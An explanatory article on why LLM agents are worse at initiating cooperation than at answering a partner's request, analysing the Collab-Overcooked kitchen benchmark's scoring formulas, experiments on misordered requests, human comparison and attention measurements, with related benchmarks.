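# Why LLM agents find it harder to start cooperation than to answer a partner's request

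## What starting a joint task requires that answering a request does not

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model chooses actions and messages step by step to reach a goal. Software describes the situation to the model, and the model writes an action or a message. The software carries it out, adds the result to the description, and repeats the cycle. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in June 2025.

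When several agents share a task, often none of them has everything the task requires, so one has to ask another. In *Collab-Overcooked*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored asking and answering separately in a simulated kitchen, and most of the larger models they tested were better at answering. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran a different test on eight models, and four of them were better at asking.

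Agents share a task in much the same way in most such experiments. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation framework in which each agent receives an observation at its turn. Some of it is public, such as the state of the shared work, and some is private, such as materials that only this agent holds. The agent picks an action from its own list, a controller checks that the rules allow it, and the shared state changes accordingly. Agents also send each other text messages, and a message affects the receiver by changing what it reads before it next acts. Chen and colleagues treat skill in this exchange as separate from skill at solving problems alone.

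Initiating here means noticing that a task needs a partner and sending that partner an unprompted request or proposal for joint action. Responding means acting on a request or proposal that a partner has sent. In Sun and colleagues' slightly narrower definitions, an agent initiates when it realises that its own limits keep it from finishing the task and asks for specific actions, and it responds when it adjusts its plan to such a request and to the current state of the kitchen. Linguists who study conversation call a request and its reply an adjacency pair. A request creates an expectation of a reply, but can itself be made without any prior expectation.

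### The cook, the assistant and the pumpkin

Baked pumpkin soup is one of the thirty dishes in Sun and colleagues' kitchen. The cook has the recipe, the oven and the pot. The assistant has the ingredients, the chopping board and the clean dishes. They pass things over a counter. Both can see the whole kitchen, but the assistant never sees the recipe. The recipe has four lines, none of which mentions the assistant: cut a pumpkin into slices, bake the slices, cook them in a pot, and fill a dish with the soup and deliver it.

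Before any pumpkin moves, the cook has to do five things.

1. Notice that it cannot cut the pumpkin. The cook must compare the first line of the recipe with the list of its own actions and see that cutting is missing there.
2. Know that the assistant can. Here the cook's prompt (the text the model receives) includes the assistant's list of actions, so the knowledge is at hand. In a larger group the cook might have to find out.
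3. Choose the action. "Cut a pumpkin into slices" is one line for a human reader and five actions for the assistant: pick up a pumpkin, put it on the board, cut it, pick up the slices, put them on the counter where the cook can reach them.
4. Choose the moment. A request to cut is useless while the board is empty, and a second request after the cutting may send the assistant off for another pumpkin. The soup also needs a dish, which only the assistant can fetch, and a good time to ask for it is while the slices bake.
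5. Phrase the request so that it names the right action and the right object. Sun and colleagues make the cook write each action it wants inside a formal request command, next to a sentence in ordinary English.

Suppose the cook says "pick up the pumpkin and cut it". The assistant has to work out which objects and actions the sentence refers to, and check whether it is already holding something and whether the board is free. It also has to supply any step the sentence leaves out, such as putting the pumpkin on the board before cutting it. It does not need to know the recipe or what the slices are for.

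Answering a request can take more than copying it. In one run with DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, the cook asked only for the pumpkin to be cut. The assistant added the step of putting it on the board, and its plan worked. In another run, the cook left out the same step for an eggplant, the assistant copied the request unchanged, and the plan failed. Sun and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs do not show how often either outcome occurs.

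A request settles the goal, the partner and the timing for the agent that receives it. The two sides also get different feedback. A rule-based checker in this kitchen returns an error message when an agent attempts an invalid action, so an assistant that tries to cut on an empty board finds out at once. A cook that tries to cut also gets an error. But a cook that waits when it should have asked has done nothing invalid, so it gets no error message.

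Some of the gap might arise just because asking takes more decisions in a row than answering. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each decision right 90 percent of the time and that the errors are independent. It would then get all five decisions in asking right 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and all three in answering right 73 percent of the time (0.9³). Asking would look harder even if the model had no particular weakness in taking the initiative. In real exchanges, a bad request can also spoil the answer and lower both scores, but any other explanation has to explain the gap better than the number of decisions does.

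### Four kinds of initiative

Researchers use the word "initiative" to mean at least four different things, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

An agent asks for help when it needs its partner to perform an action that it cannot perform itself, as when the cook wants the pumpkin cut. Sun and colleagues measure this, as do Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026) in *DecArena*, which distributes software tools across a network of agents. One agent receives the task. Only the agent that owns a tool can run it, and each agent can talk only to its immediate neighbours, so a request may have to pass through several agents.

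Asking for information is different from asking for work. A cook may be able to bake the slices itself but need to ask how long to bake them. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests such requests with programming and database tasks in which annotators have hidden or made unclear three to five necessary facts. The agent can recover them by questioning a simulated human, and its score drops if it misses a gap or asks useless questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 43 planning tasks in which an operator holds facts missing from the agent's records, and optimisation software determines which of those facts would change the best plan. The test by Yadav and colleagues also involves requests for information, since its agents need data held by other agents and a public directory lists who holds what. The two results that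 seem to contradict each other therefore concern different kinds of request. In the kitchen the cook asks for work, while in Yadav and colleagues' test the agents ask for data whose location they already know.

Proposing a plan means directing how the partners should do the task, as when the cook suggests that the assistant fetch a dish while the slices bake. Research that predates LLMs already distinguished this from merely leading the conversation. In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, Chu-Carroll and Brown give the example of a student who wants to take a course in language processing and asks who teaches it. An adviser who points out that the student lacks a prerequisite takes over the conversation, which they call dialogue initiative. An adviser who also recommends another course takes over the planning as well, which they call task initiative. In about a quarter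 of the turns in the planning dialogues they annotated, one party led the conversation while the other led the planning. Task initiative was also hard to label. Agreement among three coders, corrected for chance, was 0.57, below the 0.67 that Chu-Carroll and Brown cite as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, though they attribute part of this to lopsided data.

Newer work on LLM agents uses both looser and stricter versions of the idea. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to mark every message that directs the work or establishes a shared belief, then computes how evenly the partners divide such messages. With two partners, an even split scores 1 and a nine-to-one split scores about 0.47. The score is the same whether the human or the agent leads more, so it cannot by itself show that an agent is passive. The prompt in *Narrowing the Collaboration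 Gap, Probably* (2026) puts two agents in a maze, gives each a map with some cells hidden, and requires them to agree on every move. One of them has to suggest a direction, and one wrong move loses the game.

Offering help unasked reverses the roles, as when the assistant sees the soup nearly ready and fetches a dish before the cook says anything. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) defines proactivity as behaviour that anticipates and meets a user's needs "without an explicit request". In *ProACT* (2026), an agent follows a group conversation and must decide whether to step in, and it loses credit for interrupting when the conversation is going well. Yadav and colleagues' measure of how many requests receive a truthful reply also counts helpful messages that nobody requested, so one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 108 percent.

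The boundary between initiating and responding is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. An assistant that replies "which pumpkin?" is requesting information while responding to a request. According to *The Effects of System Initiative during Conversational Collaborative Search* (2022), clarifying questions from a search system tend to come shortly after a request, and people readily see why the system is asking. A suggestion about the task isn't tied to a recent request in this way and may need a justification. An agent that asks good clarifying questions may therefore be showing skill at responding, and could still leave the pumpkin uncut when nobody has spoken first.

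### Three reasons an agent may fail to ask

If a cook never asks its assistant to cut the pumpkin, the pumpkin stays whole and the assistant stays idle, whatever the cause. The cook may not have seen the need, may not have known what to ask or whom, or may have been unwilling. Research on people makes similar distinctions. According to *Antecedents and consequences of academic help-seeking in online STEM learning*, students must monitor their understanding, recognise that they need help and act on that recognition. The model of help-seeking for mental health problems in *Autonomy versus support* adds two decisions between recognising the need and acting: what type of help to look for, and whether one is ready to engage with it.

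An agent that does not see the need to ask for help would be expected to wait or guess, and its written reasoning should not mention an obstacle. Pointing out the obstacle should then be enough to make it ask. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, test for this by giving models ambiguous questions to answer and separately having them judge whether a question is ambiguous. A model that cannot recognize ambiguity should fail at both tasks. If a model judges correctly but still answers without asking, its failure to ask has another cause.

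An agent that does not know what to ask, or whom, is likely to name the wrong action, leave out a step, or ask the wrong partner or too many partners. If it cannot identify any partner, it may send nothing. Information about partners should help such an agent, but encouragement should not. Cheng and colleagues test both. In one condition, the prompt urges agents to seek help actively. In another, the agent with the task learns which agent owns each tool and the shortest route to it.

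Here, an "unwilling" model is one that tends to carry on alone or stay silent even though it can state the need and could compose the request. The word implies no feelings. Such a model should name both the obstacle and the partner in its reasoning but make no request, and a reward or a firm instruction should change its behaviour where more information does not. The same tendency might appear when a model answers requests. Yadav and colleagues check for that by having software make all the requests, so that a model only has to send what others want. Training that rewards models for carrying out instructions is one suspected source of unwillingness to ask.

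These predictions overlap. A prompt that urges an agent to ask may also make it look for obstacles, so if the agent then improves, the original problem could have been either blindness or unwillingness. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because a model may produce it to rationalise a choice, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. Several causes can also operate in the same set of tasks. Trinh and colleagues describe some agents that hold confident wrong beliefs and detect no gap, others that register their uncertainty but still go wrong, and others that ask questions too broad to be useful.

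Several kinds of study provide evidence on the gap between asking and answering. Sun and colleagues observe both sides of an exchange and compare each with a hand-written sequence of correct actions, which gives fine detail but works only for tasks whose solutions are known in advance. Yadav and colleagues replace one side with software, which makes causes easier to identify but the exchange less natural. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) first measures how well a model solves a maze alone and then splits the map between two copies of it, so a drop in performance suggests a problem with collaboration rather than maze-solving skill. Other experiments change which agent speaks first. Records of agents at work show what happens outside the laboratory, where nobody controls the conditions. Comparisons across training methods, prompts and assigned roles help show whether a reluctance to ask is built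 into the models or depends on how people set them up.

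## A benchmark that scores requests and responses separately

Before Collab-Overcooked, most tests of cooperating LLM agents scored a team only on whether it finished its task. Sun and colleagues compared seven such benchmarks and found that none fully forced the agents to cooperate, so a team could score well while one agent did all the work. They also found that when a team failed, its score didn't show whether one agent had asked for the wrong thing or the other had mishandled a sensible request.

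Sun and colleagues based their benchmark on Overcooked-AI, a research version of a video game in which cooks race to fill orders. In four of its five kitchens, the players share one space and the same equipment. The new benchmark splits the space in two and checks every request and every response against a list of correct actions.

### The divided kitchen

The cook's half of the kitchen has the pot, the oven and the hatch for finished orders. The assistant's half includes a blender. The cook has eight kinds of action and the assistant has six. Both can take some of the same actions, such as picking things up and waiting.

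At each step, software gives the model the state of the kitchen, the agent's own successful actions so far, lessons from its earlier errors, and the actions both agents currently plan. The cook can therefore check what the assistant is about to do to avoid repeating a request. The model then writes an analysis, a plan and, optionally, a message. A message opens a conversation in which the agents take turns until one of them ends it or they reach a limit, and then they make their plans.

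To get an apple, the cook writes two formal request commands: request(pickup(apple, ingredient_dispenser)) and then request(place_obj_on_counter()).

The cook's prompt includes a warning that the cook cannot complete all the steps alone, and a routine that involves asking the assistant to fetch and prepare ingredients. It also includes an instruction to mark any action that only the assistant can perform as a request. So the kitchen mostly tests whether a cook that has been told to ask can work out what to ask for and when. It is a weak test of whether a model would ask without a reminder.

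The thirty dishes are divided into six difficulty levels of five dishes each. A boiled egg, at level 1, takes two collaborative actions: the assistant picks up the egg and puts it on the counter. Level 2 adds cutting and a clean dish, and the pumpkin soup is at level 3. A level 6 patty has three vegetables to prepare and takes 17 collaborative actions. The dishes at each level share one workflow and differ only in their ingredients, so familiarity with a particular ingredient gives a model little advantage.

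A run fails if it takes more than 1.5 times the shortest possible time. Sun and colleagues chose that factor after trying others. When they allowed only the shortest possible time, even GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested, failed most dishes. A factor of 2 barely helped a smaller model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the harder levels, and it required more computing. Each model cooked every dish ten times, for fifty runs per level.

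### How a request earns credit

For every dish, Sun and colleagues wrote out by hand the correct sequence of actions for each agent. These sequences are the reference trajectories. Some dishes have several, because it may not matter which of two vegetables the assistant fetches first, and the software then uses whichever one fits the agent's behaviour best. The Trajectory Efficiency Score (TES) measures the fit:

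TES = (1 + β²) × D / (m + β² × n)

In this formula, m is the number of actions in the reference trajectory, and n is the number of actions the agent has taken. D is the number of reference actions the agent has completed in the right order, counting from the first. The constant β controls how much unnecessary actions lower the score. It is set to 0.95, which is close to 1, so TES is roughly D divided by the average of m and n. An agent that follows the reference trajectory exactly scores 1. Leaving out steps lowers the score because D stays small, and adding unnecessary steps lowers it because n grows while D does not.

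TES is strict about order because it counts from the first action. Sun and colleagues give the example of an assistant that should chop some tofu and put it on the counter, which takes five actions. The assistant picks up the tofu, puts it on the board and cuts it, but then picks up an egg and puts that on the counter. ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlap between two sequences, counts the last action as correct because putting something on the counter appears in both sequences, so it gives 0.8. TES stops counting at the egg and gives 0.6.

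To judge a single contribution, Sun and colleagues compute how much it changes the score. This is the Incremental Trajectory Efficiency Score (ITES):

ITES = TES with the new actions − TES without them

For a request, the new actions are the ones the cook asked for, added to the assistant's history as if the assistant had carried them out. For a response, they are the actions of the assistant itself. A positive ITES counts as a success, and zero or a negative number counts as a failure. Initiating Capability (IC) and Responding Capability (RC) are the shares of successes:

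IC = requests with ITES above 0 / N

RC = responses with ITES above 0 / N

In both formulas, N is the number of collaborations the task requires. The benchmark scores both requests and responses against the assistant's reference trajectory. IC depends on whether the cook named the right actions, and RC on whether the assistant took them.

For the pumpkin soup, the assistant's reference trajectory has seven actions. The first five get the slices onto the counter, and the last two are picking up a dish and putting it on the counter. With m = 7 and β² = 0.9025, a correct first request scores 1.9025 × 1 / (7 + 0.9025 × 1), or 0.241. The table shows the calculation for that request and some alternatives.

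| What the assistant has done | What the cook requests | D | n | TES before | TES after | Result for IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up a pumpkin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.241 | Success |
| Nothing | Cut | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Failure |
| Picked up a pumpkin | Put it on the board | 2 | 2 | 0.241 | 0.432 | Success |
| Picked up a pumpkin | Pick up a pumpkin again | 1 | 2 | 0.241 | 0.216 | Failure |
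| Picked up a pumpkin | Cut | 1 | 2 | 0.241 | 0.216 | Failure |

Cutting is necessary, but the cook's request for it fails if it comes too early. The request leaves TES at zero if the assistant has done nothing. If the assistant is holding the pumpkin but has not yet put it on the board, the request lowers TES by the same amount as a pointless repetition would.

IC and RC depend only on whether TES rises, not on how much, so a request can succeed even if most of it is useless. Suppose the assistant has picked up the pumpkin, and the cook asks for the correct next action along with seven useless ones. TES still rises, from 0.241 to 0.252, so the request succeeds if the software scores it as a whole, as the formula implies.

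The scores also penalize a nearly harmless change in order. The soup has only one reference trajectory, and fetching the dish comes near the end of it. A cook fails if it asks for the dish before the pumpkin, and so does an assistant that obeys, although leaving a dish on the counter would do little more than delay the pair briefly. Both quirks affect requests and responses alike, so they can distort the two scores more easily than the gap between them.

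### What the models and the volunteers did

Sun and colleagues first published results for ten models, then for eleven in a May 2025 version and thirteen in the final version, which appeared in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The table shows how often, in percent, five of the original ten models finished a dish in time. GPT-4o and o1-mini are OpenAI models, Llama is from Meta and Qwen is from Alibaba.

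| Level | Example | Collaborative actions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boiled egg | 2 | 94 | 88 | 78 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | Baked potato slices | 5 | 86 | 76 | 64 | 42 | 2 |
| 3 | Baked pumpkin soup | 7 | 68 | 56 | 14 | 22 | 0 |
| 4 | Eggplant and chickpea stew | 9 | 34 | 22 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | Mashed potato and pea patty | 12 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
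| 6 | Potato, carrot and onion patty | 17 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek-R1, which was added in the eleven-model version, did much better. It finished every level 1 dish and 30 percent of those at level 6. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. But o1-mini is also a reasoning model, and it almost never succeeded once a recipe required cutting and a dish. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their success rates are weak evidence of what current models can do in such a kitchen.

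Each level has fifty runs, so one run changes the success rate by two percentage points. GPT-4o's apparent recovery from level 5 to level 6 is an increase from one success to two, which could be due to chance. Chance could also explain its lead over DeepSeek-V3 at level 4.

The decline across levels is too steep to come only from the growing number of steps. GPT-4o finished 94 percent of the dishes that take two collaborative actions. If each action had kept the same chance of success at every level, the model would have finished about 59 percent of the dishes that take 17 (0.94^(17/2)), but it finished 4 percent. Individual steps must have become less reliable as the recipes grew, or the pairs must have lost time on mistakes and run into the limit. Sun and colleagues name consistency, both within a task and across levels, as the main bottleneck.

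A second measure, Progress Completeness, averages the final TES of the two agents, which gives credit for unfinished dishes. GPT-4o scored 86 out of 100 at level 1, where it finished 94 percent of the dishes, so even successful runs must have contained unnecessary or misordered actions. At level 5 it finished almost no dishes but still scored 29. The teams usually made some progress before they failed, so IC and RC can include some successes even from dishes that never reached the hatch.

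For comparison, ten volunteers played in five pairs. Each pair received two randomly chosen dishes from each level, so every level had ten trials. The volunteers saw the same information as the models, on a screen designed for people. Sun and colleagues set time limits of 10, 15 and 20 seconds and scored the volunteers' requests and responses with the same formulas they used for the models. The comparison is rough because a single trial changes a level's success rate by ten percentage points, and the volunteers faced time pressure that the models did not. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also state in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, a form that accompanies the conference paper, that they collected no demographic data on the volunteers.

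Most of the models with at least 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) had a higher RC than IC, meaning that the assistant's actions moved the dish forward more often than the cook's requests did. In the May 2025 version, Sun and colleagues chart the models' scores without printing the values, so the direction of the gap is clearer than its size. In the abstract of the November version, which covers thirteen models, they still report "significant shortcomings in active collaboration".

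### How responses can succeed more often than requests

RC can exceed IC, even though the assistant depends on the cook to tell it what to do and we might expect a bad request to produce a bad response. Sun and colleagues describe four runs, one for each combination of success and failure, that show why.

| | The assistant's response succeeds | The assistant's response fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The cook's request succeeds** | Bell pepper: the assistant copies a correct request | Cauliflower: the assistant gets a name wrong in a correct request |
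| **The cook's request fails** | Pumpkin: the assistant adds a missing step | Eggplant: the assistant copies a request with a missing step |

For the bell pepper, the cook reasons that only the assistant can reach the ingredients. It asks the assistant to pick up a pepper and put it on the counter, and the assistant's plan consists of exactly those two actions. For the cauliflower, the cook correctly lists four actions, and the assistant understands them. But the assistant writes "dispenser" where the software accepts only "ingredient_dispenser", so its first action is invalid and the rest of the plan cannot proceed. The other two are the runs in which the cook forgets to have the vegetable put on the board. (The paper's headings for the pumpkin and cauliflower cases are the wrong way round, as its own descriptions of the two runs make clear.)

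The bell pepper and the eggplant have no effect on the gap between the scores. A double success adds one to both counts, and a double failure adds nothing to either. Only the mixed cases make a difference:

RC − IC = (bad requests that the assistant rescued − good requests that the assistant spoiled) / N

A model therefore has a higher RC than IC if, as an assistant, it rescues more bad requests than it spoils good ones.

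Rescues need not be common for RC to come out ahead. Suppose a set of dishes requires 100 collaborations, and the assistant spoils 5 percent of good requests. If the cook gets 60 requests right, the assistant spoils three of them and has to rescue only four of the 40 bad ones for RC to be higher. If the cook gets 80 right, the assistant spoils four and has to rescue five of the 20 bad ones. A worse cook gives the assistant more bad requests to rescue, so a model that is a poor cook can have a higher RC even if it is a mediocre assistant.

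The formula also shows that the gap comes from requests the cook made and got wrong. Requests the cook never made contribute almost nothing to it, although silence is the failure people are most likely to picture when they hear that a model is bad at initiating. When the cook leaves out a necessary request, IC loses a success, and RC normally loses one too because the assistant has nothing to respond to. The exception is when the assistant does the right thing unasked. A cook could therefore stay silent half the time, and both scores would fall together.

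The finding is therefore narrower than it sounds, but its likely cause is easier to locate. Of the three possible reasons for a failure to ask, the kitchen mainly provides evidence for the second, not knowing what to ask for. The cook in the pumpkin run saw that it needed help, picked the right partner and spoke up, but left out one step.

### Why the measure favours the assistant

A correct request in this kitchen contains the correct response, because the cook has already translated a line of the recipe into a list of actions that the assistant can copy. Sun and colleagues need the formal request command to compute IC automatically, but it gives the responder most of the answer. If the cook could only say "I need sliced pumpkin", the assistant would have to work out the actions, and some of the errors that now lower IC would lower RC instead.

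A bad request is also easier to correct in this benchmark than it might be elsewhere. In the pumpkin run, the missing step involved the assistant's own chopping board and an action on its list. The cook had also written in English that the assistant should cut the pumpkin after picking it up, and the assistant was already planning to fetch a pumpkin. It didn't need to know the recipe to add the missing step.

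Error messages may help the assistant further. Sun and colleagues define ITES in terms of "newly executed actions", which suggests that a response could succeed if the assistant first plans something invalid, gets an error message and corrects itself. But they count the invalid plan in the cauliflower example as a failed response, which suggests that corrections don't count. If corrections do count, a second chance can raise the assistant's RC score, while an incomplete request gets no such chance. In both the pumpkin and the eggplant runs, the assistant received the faulty request as the cook had written it.

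The larger problem is that the two scores come from different jobs. A model's IC comes mainly from its turns as the cook, and its RC mainly from its turns as the assistant. The cook has to follow the recipe, keep track of what is in the oven and the pot, decide which steps to do itself, and plan ahead for two agents. The assistant has fewer actions to choose from and can wait for orders. A model may score lower as the cook because it is bad at asking or at managing a recipe while doing several other things. To tell these apart, one would have to vary who holds the recipe independently of who makes the requests, for example by showing the recipe to both agents.

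The assistant does not know which vegetable the dish needs, so it cannot correct a request for the wrong one. If it faithfully carries out a mistaken request, RC still counts that as a failure. The cook, by contrast, gets considerable help from a prompt that tells it to ask and lists what the assistant can do. Without that help, more cooks might fail to ask at all, and both scores would probably be lower.

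On balance, the design makes a higher RC easy to obtain, though that does not make the finding wrong. The models did write faulty requests, and other copies of the same models corrected some of them, so a model often had the knowledge needed for a correct request when it played the other part. But the scores cannot establish a general weakness in taking the initiative. That would take either a test that keeps one side fixed while the other varies, as when Yadav and colleagues let software play one side, or a closer look at which steps the requests leave out, which Sun and colleagues also provide.

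### When neither agent needs the other

In the original kitchen, an agent cannot finish the dish without asking its partner for help. *Beyond Task Success*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds layouts in which either agent could complete the dish alone. Cooperation there saves effort but isn't required, so an agent has to judge whether a request is worth making. This is closer to ordinary work, where people can usually get by alone but might do better to ask.

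In the new layouts, a cook that never speaks can still deliver the soup, only more slowly, so the success rate no longer shows the failure to ask. *Beyond Task Success* therefore looks for inefficient teamwork in the record of each run. It checks how many actions were redundant, whether partners responded in time, whether messages were useful, and whether a team still worked well when one model replaced another.

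Across three families of models, high success rates often came with redundant actions, corrections by the rule checker, and requests that the partner fulfilled late or not at all. RC can miss some of these failures to respond because TES accounts for the order of actions but not their timing. A late response can therefore still count as a success if it moves the dish forward.

The results also depended strongly on which model played which part. The tests count model A as cook with model B as assistant as a different team from B as cook with A as assistant. With two copies of one model, a weak cook and a weak assistant are hard to tell apart, because each affects the other's score. Swapping the roles of two different models makes it easier to see which one is responsible for a result. If a team does well only when A is the cook, A may be good at directing the work, or B may be bad at it.

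*Beyond Task Success* also tested prompts and supporting software that lead a model to consider what its partner knows and intends. These improved some measures but did not reliably remove the failures. An agent can apparently consider its partner's point of view and still send a request that goes unanswered, or fail to answer its partner's request.

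## Tests of why requests go wrong in the cooking game

A cook in the divided kitchen can ask the right partner for the wrong thing. To find out why, Sun and colleagues took single moments from recorded runs and changed one feature of the task at a time. They used level 3 dishes, such as the pumpkin soup, and tested the five actions required by the first line of the recipe, from picking up the vegetable to putting the slices on the counter. In the May 2025 version of the paper, they also examined the internals of two models to see which parts of the prompt influenced them, and then changed that influence.

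### Requests get worse after the first action

In a live run, a bad request late in a recipe may only be the result of an earlier mistake. Experiment A avoids this by testing requests from fixed points in the game. For each of the five actions, Sun and colleagues picked five scenes from the records in which that action was due next. Each scene included the state of the kitchen and fragments of the agent's memory. Four models received each scene 20 times, with the same prompt as in normal play, giving 500 requests per model. A request succeeded if its ITES was above zero, as in the benchmark.

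All four models did well on the first action and worse on later ones. Each trial was a single request from a fixed starting point, so neither the time limit nor a chain of mistakes made during the test can explain the decline.

The 100 trials per action come from only five scenes, so the size of the decline is less certain than it would be with 100 independent trials. With independent trials, a success rate of 80 percent would have a standard error of four percentage points, but this would rise to about 18 points if a model nearly always succeeded in some scenes and nearly always failed in others. The true standard error is probably between the two.

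Sun and colleagues sorted the failed requests by hand into three types. The examples in the table assume that the assistant is holding a pumpkin and should now put it on the board.

| Error | What the cook requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premature | An action that belongs to a later scene | Cut the pumpkin |
| Repeated | An action that belongs to an earlier scene | Pick up a pumpkin |
| Irrelevant | An action that the dish does not require from the assistant | Pick up an egg |

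Premature and repeated requests became more frequent as the task went on for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and more so for Llama, the smaller model. A cook that makes either error has identified an action the dish needs, but not the one needed at that point.

Some growth in repeated requests is expected, because the number of earlier actions that could be repeated rises from none when the first action is due to four when the fifth is due. Fewer actions remain to be requested too early as the work proceeds, so the growth in premature requests is better evidence that the models were losing track of where they were in the sequence.

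The models also had to respond in these scenes, and their responses often failed when the request had been wrong. Sun and colleagues conclude that initiating is the main bottleneck. The cook's mistakes clearly lead to mistakes by the assistant. But an assistant without a recipe has little besides the request to go on, so even a model that was good at responding would sometimes fail after a wrong request.

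### A recipe with one action per line

A cook might lose track of which step comes next because the recipe is too coarse. If one line covers five actions, the cook has to work out what they are before it can choose the next one. In Experiment B, Sun and colleagues split the recipe's first line into five, with one line for each action, such as picking up the vegetable or putting it on the board, so the cook no longer had to break the line down itself.

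The scores rose with the new recipe, so part of the difficulty had been breaking the recipe line down into actions. This fits the runs in which DeepSeek-V3 asked for a vegetable to be cut without first asking for it to be put on the board, an action that the new recipe writes out.

But the models still did worse on later actions than on the first. In the first version of their paper, Sun and colleagues wrote that the decline was not due to a limited ability to break down tasks. In the May version, they wrote more cautiously that ambiguity in planning was not the only cause. That wording is better, because the higher scores show that the coarse recipe had hurt the models' performance.

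### Moving the next action to the top

Later actions might also be harder to request, wherever they come in the recipe. Asking for slices to be picked up from the board may be harder than asking for a whole pumpkin. Experiment C tests this by moving the next required action to line one without changing it. To test the second action, for example, the recipe listed putting the pepper on the board first, then cutting it, moving the slices to the counter, and only then having a pepper picked up.

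GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B now did much better on the actions they had handled badly, and most of the decline disappeared. The models could compose these requests, since the same ones succeeded from the top of the list. The difference was that the cook no longer had to compare the kitchen with the recipe, work out which lines were finished, and find the next one.

The experiment therefore suggests that the models lose track of the current step. They improved even though the reordered recipe made no sense, since nobody can put slices on a counter before picking up the pepper. They seem to have relied more on a line's position than on whether the sequence was physically possible.

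A simpler explanation also fits this result. The cook may never track the current step at all, rather than lose track of it. A cook that ignored the kitchen and always asked for whatever is on line one would get every first action right and every later one wrong with the recipe from Experiment B. With the reordered recipes from Experiment C, it would get everything right.

The errors in Experiment A count somewhat against this explanation. A cook that only read the top line would mostly repeat itself, but the models also asked for things too early. Some early requests could still come from copying the top line, though, because in the original recipe that line mentions cutting. A cook that copied it literally would ask for cutting before the vegetable was on the board. Sorting the errors the same way for the recipe with one action per line would separate the two explanations better. So would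 testing a recipe in its normal order with a mark next to the current line, which would show the cook its place without moving any lines.

Sun and colleagues suggest that pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, leaves it with a bias toward items early in a sequence. They also suggest that models have a limited ability to track long chains of actions. Experiment C shows that position matters a great deal, but it does not show which of these causes explains the effect or whether pretraining is responsible for either.

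### Volunteers with less time to think

The human players provide a rough check on whether only language models have this difficulty. They could talk to each other aloud, and their time limits covered talking, thinking and choosing an action at each step, but not entering it.

With 20 seconds per step, people's IC fell from 98.0 percent at level 1 to 87.5 percent at level 6, and their RC fell from 98.0 to 90.5 percent. With 10 seconds, IC at level 6 was 78.3 percent and RC was 82.1 percent. Sun and colleagues fairly describe the difference between IC and RC as minimal in people and more pronounced in models, but it is nearly always in the same direction in both. People's RC was higher than their IC in 16 of the 18 combinations of level and time limit, with one tie and one reversal. Averaged over the six levels, the gap was 2.8 percentage points with 10 seconds per step and about 1.2 with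 15 or 20.

Ten volunteers are too few to put much weight on a difference of one or two points, but the figures are consistent with directing the work in this kitchen taking more attention than following directions, for people as well as for models. People also recovered from their mistakes, finishing at least 90 percent of their dishes at every level, even with only 10 seconds, though their less efficient actions lowered their other scores.

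### What the models attended to

For the May 2025 version, Sun and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. A language model reads its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a new token, it draws information from the earlier ones, and attention weights determine how much it draws from each. The model computes a score s for how well each earlier token matches what it is currently looking for, and turns the scores into weights:

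weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here n is the number of earlier tokens. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a model can give more attention to one part of a prompt only by giving less to the rest. A large model computes attention many times in parallel and in many layers, each time with different weights.

A prompt in the kitchen is about 2,000 tokens long. Sun and colleagues divided it into five or six parts, depending on whether the model was initiating or responding. Among the parts were the rules for collaborating, the recipe (for the cook only), the observation of the kitchen, and the collaboration context, which holds earlier exchanges and the partner's current instruction. For each part, they added up the attention that the model's first output token gave to it. They then computed the correlation between that sum and success, as measured by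 ITES, for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 72B at levels 1 and 5. (The numbers 7B and 72B give the models' parameters in billions.)

When a model was initiating, successful and failed requests differed in how much attention it gave to the collaboration rules and the recipe. When it was responding, they differed in how much attention it gave to the collaboration rules, the observation of the kitchen and the collaboration context. These results were the same for both models and at both levels.

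Sun and colleagues interpret the failed responses as excessive deference to the partner. In the eggplant run, for example, the assistant copied the faulty request although its own observation of the kitchen showed an empty board. That run used DeepSeek-V3, so it illustrates the behaviour but is not evidence about attention in the Qwen models. A cook has no instruction to defer to, so it has to derive the next action from the recipe and then recognise from the rules that it should request that action. A tendency to follow the partner closely would therefore help an assistant when the request is right and hurt it when the request is wrong, but it would not help a cook that has to speak first.

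Attention and failure could be correlated without one causing the other. Late in a recipe, the action history is longer and may take a larger share of the attention because it contains more tokens. Experiment A shows that requests also fail more often at that stage.

The measurement also stops at the first output token. The game's format requires every reply to open with a label for the analysis, and the plan with its request commands comes later. Attention changes with every token, so a model that gives little weight to the recipe while writing the label may well attend to it more while writing the plan. The measurement shows how the model takes in the prompt before it has written any reasoning, which may be why it predicts success at all, but not what the model attends to while it writes the request.

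### Changing the attention directly

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the attention pattern they had found in successful cases helped cause the success. They shifted the attention of the two Qwen models towards that pattern and reran cases that had failed. Results on those cases improved by 35 to 64 percent.

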